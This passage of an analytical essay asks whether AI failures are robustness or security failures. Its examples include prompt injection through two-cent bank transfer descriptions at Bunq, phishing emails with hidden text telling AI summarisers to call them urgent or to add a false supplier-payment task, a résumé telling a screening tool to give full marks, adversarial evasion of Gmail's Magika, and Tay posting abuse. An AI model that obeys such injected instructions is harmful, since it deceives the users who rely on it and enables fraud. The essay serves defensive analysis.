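Attempts at Bunq were very cheap. Suppose that each injected description has a separate 1% chance of getting past a bank's defenses, and that an attacker sends one to each of 10,000 customers who later ask about their transactions. At €0.02 each, the transfers would cost €200, and about 100 customers would see a fake message.

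Even that calculation may overstate how well the defenses work. All the customers use the same assistant, so a description that works on one of them will probably work on many. An attacker with an account at the bank could mount a black-box attack by sending transfers to that account and questioning the assistant until a description worked. 500 attempts would cost €10. The attacker could then send transfers with that description to all the other customers.

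In the Bunq test, one carefully written message defeated the bank's guardrails, but a single success is not enough to estimate how often other messages would succeed, at Bunq or anywhere else.

Vissers and Van hamme argue that no single measure solves the problem, and they recommend combining several. A bank can keep transaction descriptions away from the model unless a question requires them. It can also separate data from instructions more clearly, restrict the links that the assistant may show, and monitor the assistant's output for unusual behavior.

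Withholding text is the most dependable of these measures because a model can't follow an instruction it never receives. But an assistant that can't read descriptions will struggle to tell a customer what a payment was for. Restricting links limits the harm after the model has followed a malicious instruction. Blue41 and Bunq confirmed that the measures Bunq adopted resolved the vulnerability, though this doesn't rule out others.

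### Hidden instructions in real emails

Criminals have also begun to try prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed in October 2026. The attackers designed the emails to deceive both the recipient and any AI assistant that summarized their inbox.

The sample email that Barracuda examined looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge an email by its sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and included the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe it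 as legitimate or urgent. A person who had ignored the email might then open it on the assistant's advice.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details so that an employee would send the next payment to the attacker. In another example, a job applicant's résumé contained hidden instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate full marks. Barracuda recommended removing hidden text before an assistant reads a message, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details.

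Mascellino calls these "real-world examples", but the article doesn't identify a victim or a loss in any of them, and Barracuda didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign was. The emails are good evidence that attackers consider prompt injection worth trying, but weak evidence that it works.

Even if someone lost money, the cause would be hard to establish. The victim might have opened the attachment without any encouragement from an assistant. To blame the prompt injection, an investigator would need to know what the assistant's summary contained and whether the victim relied on it.

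### Attacks that use an assistant without deceiving it

An attacker can also misuse an assistant through an ordinary software flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this would happen silently.

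The software around the model failed to check whether a click was real. The result for the user could be as bad as that of a prompt injection, but the model did not mistake outside text for an instruction, so programmers can fix the flaw without making the model better at resisting misleading text. The attacker also needs the user to have installed a malicious extension, whereas at Bunq a two-cent transfer was enough.

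The same distinction matters for the largest recent theft in which an AI tool played a part. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the company's finding that the intrusion had begun months earlier.

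In June a developer who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this and replaced the computer, but the breach had exposed the roles of the wallet team's members. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after an interview with a fictitious company. On 20 October the attacker used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later the attacker used one of those machines and credentials stolen from the other developer to start the theft.

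Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. He said every other step was conventional and did not require a model.

Neither article explains what the attacker did with the tool. The attacker may have given it misleading text that made it exceed its permissions. But someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to use the engineer's access to give the tool routine requests, which would appear to come from an authorized user. The second possibility is simpler and fits the known sequence of events, since the ordinary intrusion came first. Nothing in either account points to prompt injection, so the $6.3 billion should not count as a loss caused by it.

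## Whether these cases are robustness failures or security failures

Most people would readily call the forged click in Claude for Chrome a security flaw. The two-cent transfer at Bunq, the doctored stop sign and the false lane line are harder to classify because each misled a model. Organizations that write definitions and laws for AI have put such cases in different categories.

### Definitions in use

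*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a robustness failure very broadly, as a malfunction that occurs because a system "receives abnormal or unexpected inputs". The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers a strange glare on the horizon and a sensor that breaks in a storm as well as deliberate deception. Arnold and Toner include the stop-sign stickers, along with a fictional attack in which insurgents paint school buses so that a military targeting system mistakes them for enemy vehicles. An attack is an odd example for a paper about accidents. The insurgents also use stolen source code, and the theft would be a security failure under any definition.

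The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates accidental causes of failure from deliberate ones. Its Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. Paragraph 4, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorized third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to address. Under this division, the stickers that Arnold and Toner classify as a robustness problem fall under cybersecurity.

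*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces this split to the Commission's first draft of the Act. The Act builds on 2019 ethics guidelines that treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and one of its introductory recitals still does. Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act "artificially splits" an existing concept, because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones.

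Other readers have also found Article 15 unclear. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) considers its definition of robustness not specific enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when people try to subvert its safeguards, which is close to what Nolte and colleagues call cybersecurity.

In its voluntary risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), leaves out failures that involve no attacker, yet uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks. It calls an altered input to a finished model an evasion attack and classes it as a violation of integrity, a standard category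 in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the study of such attacks is not a subset of security, safety or any other single characteristic, which means a case can be both a robustness failure and a security failure.

### The case for robustness

A classifier can be fooled even when its code contains no programming error, because the weakness lies in what the model learned from its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of experts, explains that such weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs because fixing one may require retraining the model. Retraining can be expensive and can make the model worse at handling ordinary inputs, and sometimes no fix is feasible.

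It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify the wearer. Some people wear them for that reason, but most wear them to keep the sun out of their eyes.

Someone who misleads a model often breaks no access rule. Many provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, depend on "unauthorized access" to a computer, and a person who puts a sticker on the road has not accessed a passing car's computer. Musser and colleagues point out that another provision forbids unauthorized damage, which includes impairing the integrity of a system. But that provision applies to people who transmit a program, information, code or command, and a court might not accept that placing a sticker counts as transmitting any of these.

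The same kinds of error also occur by accident. Ford and colleagues linked adversarial examples to models' ordinary errors under noise in 2019. A simplified calculation shows why we should expect a link. Take a picture with n pixels that the model labels correctly, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The noise as a whole has a size of about σ√n. Suppose that the model's answer changes at a flat boundary, a distance d from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ, however many pixels there are. Then:

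share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, d is about 2.33σ. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, a typical noisy copy is about 100σ from the original. The nearest wrong answer is therefore about 43 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Real boundaries are not flat, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an ordinary error rate under noise is enough to give a model adversarial examples, without any special defect.

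### The case for security

The same calculation shows how little ordinary reliability helps against an attacker. If engineers cut the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million, the boundary moves from 2.33σ to about 4.75σ. The attacker then has to make a change only about twice as large, even though accidental errors have become 10,000 times rarer.

Attackers also adapt to defenses. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which one team bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples and another defeated 13 defenses with attacks designed for them. A test against last year's attacks may therefore no longer be useful, whereas an old test against fog remains useful because fog does not change when an engineer improves a camera.

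Treating the problem as one of security requires a realistic threat model, which is an account of what an attacker wants and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) made this argument and pointed out how easily someone could cover a stop sign. Many researchers had assumed that attackers could make only tiny changes, but real attackers seldom face that limit.

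Later evidence supports them. ID.me, a face recognition service that several American states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others. Prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found that 100 were adversarial. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, with no optimization. A developer who defended only against small, computed changes would not have been prepared for these attacks.

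Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness does not make a model secure. Some methods produce a certificate, which guarantees that no change to a given input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this answer may already be wrong. If an attacker has altered a stop sign so that a model reads it as "speed limit 45", a certificate can guarantee that further small changes won't alter that reading, but it doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the sign.

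A common method, randomized smoothing, shows how this happens. The model labels many noisy copies of an input. If the most frequent answer has a share p₁ and the next has a share p₂, then, ignoring sampling error:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Cullen and colleagues imagine a useless classifier that gives the same answer, with a share of 0.75, whatever the input. If a single alternative gets the other 0.25, every input gets a certificate of about 0.67σ, including those the classifier gets wrong.

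Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates usually cover only specified kinds of change, and that an attacker who can see them learns where to search. Their conclusion that certificates may amount to "security theater" is a little harsh. If the original input is clean and the model labels it correctly, a certificate rules out a family of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. But a deployed system usually can't tell whether its input is clean.

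### A model error that is also a security breach

In Gmail's malware detection, an ordinary mistake by a model can become a breach because of the model's place in a larger system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a model that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to a suitable scanner. Magika identified ordinary files better than Google's older rules did, and its developers never presented it as resistant to attack. Mistaking a PDF for something else would hardly matter in a program that only chose icons for files, but in Gmail the same mistake can send malware to a scanner that can't recognize it.

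The researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by making small changes to each file. This was a white-box attack because Google had published the version it used in Gmail. Magika is only one component of Gmail's system, however. Getting malware past the entire system required further steps to evade other checks, and the researchers showed this only as a proof of concept. They had Gmail's permission and targeted no real users.

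Training on adversarial examples did not solve the problem. When the team trained a private version of the model this way, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and a stronger version fell below 90%. Attackers who made larger changes could still fool it. Google instead deployed a defense that partly scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it. An attacker can still train models on the published code, but without the key, those models poorly predict how the one in Gmail will behave. In tests, a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even with larger changes to each file.

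Scrambling is a security measure that makes the attacker's knowledge less useful without teaching the model anything about file types. It would fail against someone who obtained the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a large enough budget could also search for a working attack without the key. They aimed to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

### Three questions applied to the cases

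The table compares the cases by whether a similar failure could occur without an attacker, whether the attacker bypassed a protection or permission, and what kind of remedy would help most.

| Case | Possible without an attacker? | Protection or permission bypassed? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers | Yes, from dirt or damage | No | Better learning |
| Tencent: steering by gamepad | No | Yes, access controls | System restriction |
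| Tencent: wipers | Yes, from misleading patterns | No | Better learning |
| Tencent: false lane | Yes, from stray markings | Only an implicit one | Better learning and cross-checks |
| Tay: dictated posts | Hardly | Yes, the ban on abusive posts | System restriction |
| Tay: learned posts | Yes, from rude users | Yes, the ban on abusive posts | Both |
| Prompt injection | Occasionally | Yes, limits on the sender's authority | Both, mainly restriction |
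| Gmail's file-type model | Yes, from ordinary errors | Yes, malware scanning | Both |

Tencent's steering result is the clearest security failure, since the team broke into the computer and sent its own commands. The lane result is harder to classify, because a stray strip of paint could cause a similar error and the researchers needed no access to the car's software to place their stickers. But Musser and colleagues define vulnerability to include violations of an "implicit security policy", and surely every carmaker has an implicit policy that strangers on the street must not choose which lane a car drives in. By that standard, the false lane was both a robustness failure and a security failure. It would be absurd to exclude implicit policies, because then a company that built no protections could never have a security failure.

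The same reasoning could apply to the wipers, since an outsider operated part of the car, but the effect was so minor that calling it a security failure adds little. The stop-sign stickers showed only a robustness failure, because they were tested on a research classifier that protected nothing. In a car on the road, the same error would raise the same security problem as the false lane.

Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if hand-written rules replaced the model. The test works well for Tencent's steering attack, which would survive the replacement, and for prompt injection, which would not, because a program that only displays a transfer description would not follow instructions in it. The test works less well for attacks on lane detection, because hand-written rules for finding lines on a road might also accept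 a false line.

Whether Tay was a robustness failure or a security failure depends on how it came to post abuse. If users dictated a post, nothing malfunctioned, so there was no robustness failure. The users still got around Microsoft's efforts to keep Tay from posting abuse, which fits the definition of a security failure even though they didn't break into any system. If Tay learned abuse from its conversations, it was both a security failure and a robustness failure, the latter because the model went wrong in response to its input, and rude users with no plan could have had the same effect.

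A prompt injection also involves both kinds of failure. It is a robustness failure because the model treats data as an instruction. This could happen by accident, for example if an email told its human reader to forward a document and an assistant forwarded it. In the Bunq test, it was also a security failure because the injection let a sender who was permitted to write a transfer description send customers messages in the bank's name, which the sender had no permission to do.

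Better learning may reduce such errors, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an undesired behavior, some prompt can trigger it. Restricting what the assistant can read and do is therefore the safer main remedy.

### What the label changes

Readers who rely on the labels in public registers may choose the wrong remedy. The AI Incident Database's machine-assigned tag for the Tencent work, "lack of capability or robustness", fits the lane and wiper results. But the entry also covers the gamepad, and improving Autopilot's vision would not have kept the team out of the computer. MITRE's record of Tay has "poisoning" in its title, and Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world example of a poisoning attack. But the copy of MITRE's record on PromptRiskDB also mentions the repeat function. A developer who read only the title might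 carefully clean the training data and leave that function in place.

The label should matter less for reporting. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and according to *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024), an incident's consequences determine whether it is serious. An injury would count whether a fault or an attacker caused it.

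Whether a failure counts as a robustness failure or a security failure could affect how much a company has to do to prevent it. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" for robustness but only "resilient" for cybersecurity. This may be because companies have more control over faults than over attackers. The Act also requires organizational measures for robustness but mentions only technical ones for cybersecurity. A company might therefore prefer to describe a failure as an attack.

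That description could be disputed in a case like Tay's. The people who abused the chatbot acted deliberately, but they were not obviously "unauthorised third parties", because Microsoft had invited the public to talk to it. However, an entertainment chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

Classification can also affect the people who find a weakness. Bug bounty programs pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and each program decides which kinds it covers. One that covers only conventional software flaws would probably accept Tencent's break-in but might reject the lane stickers, even though the stickers sent a car towards oncoming traffic. Musser and colleagues explain that disclosure programs can also reduce researchers' legal risk by authorizing them to probe a product. Work outside a program's scope may not have that protection.

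The label may also affect which tests are run. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to check compliance with Article 15, including stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the data over time, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. A carmaker that treated misread signs purely as a robustness problem might photograph thousands of faded, dirty and snow-covered signs but never test stickers designed to cause misreadings. If it treated them purely as a security problem, it might defeat every sticker its red team produced without learning how often its cars misread signs in snow.
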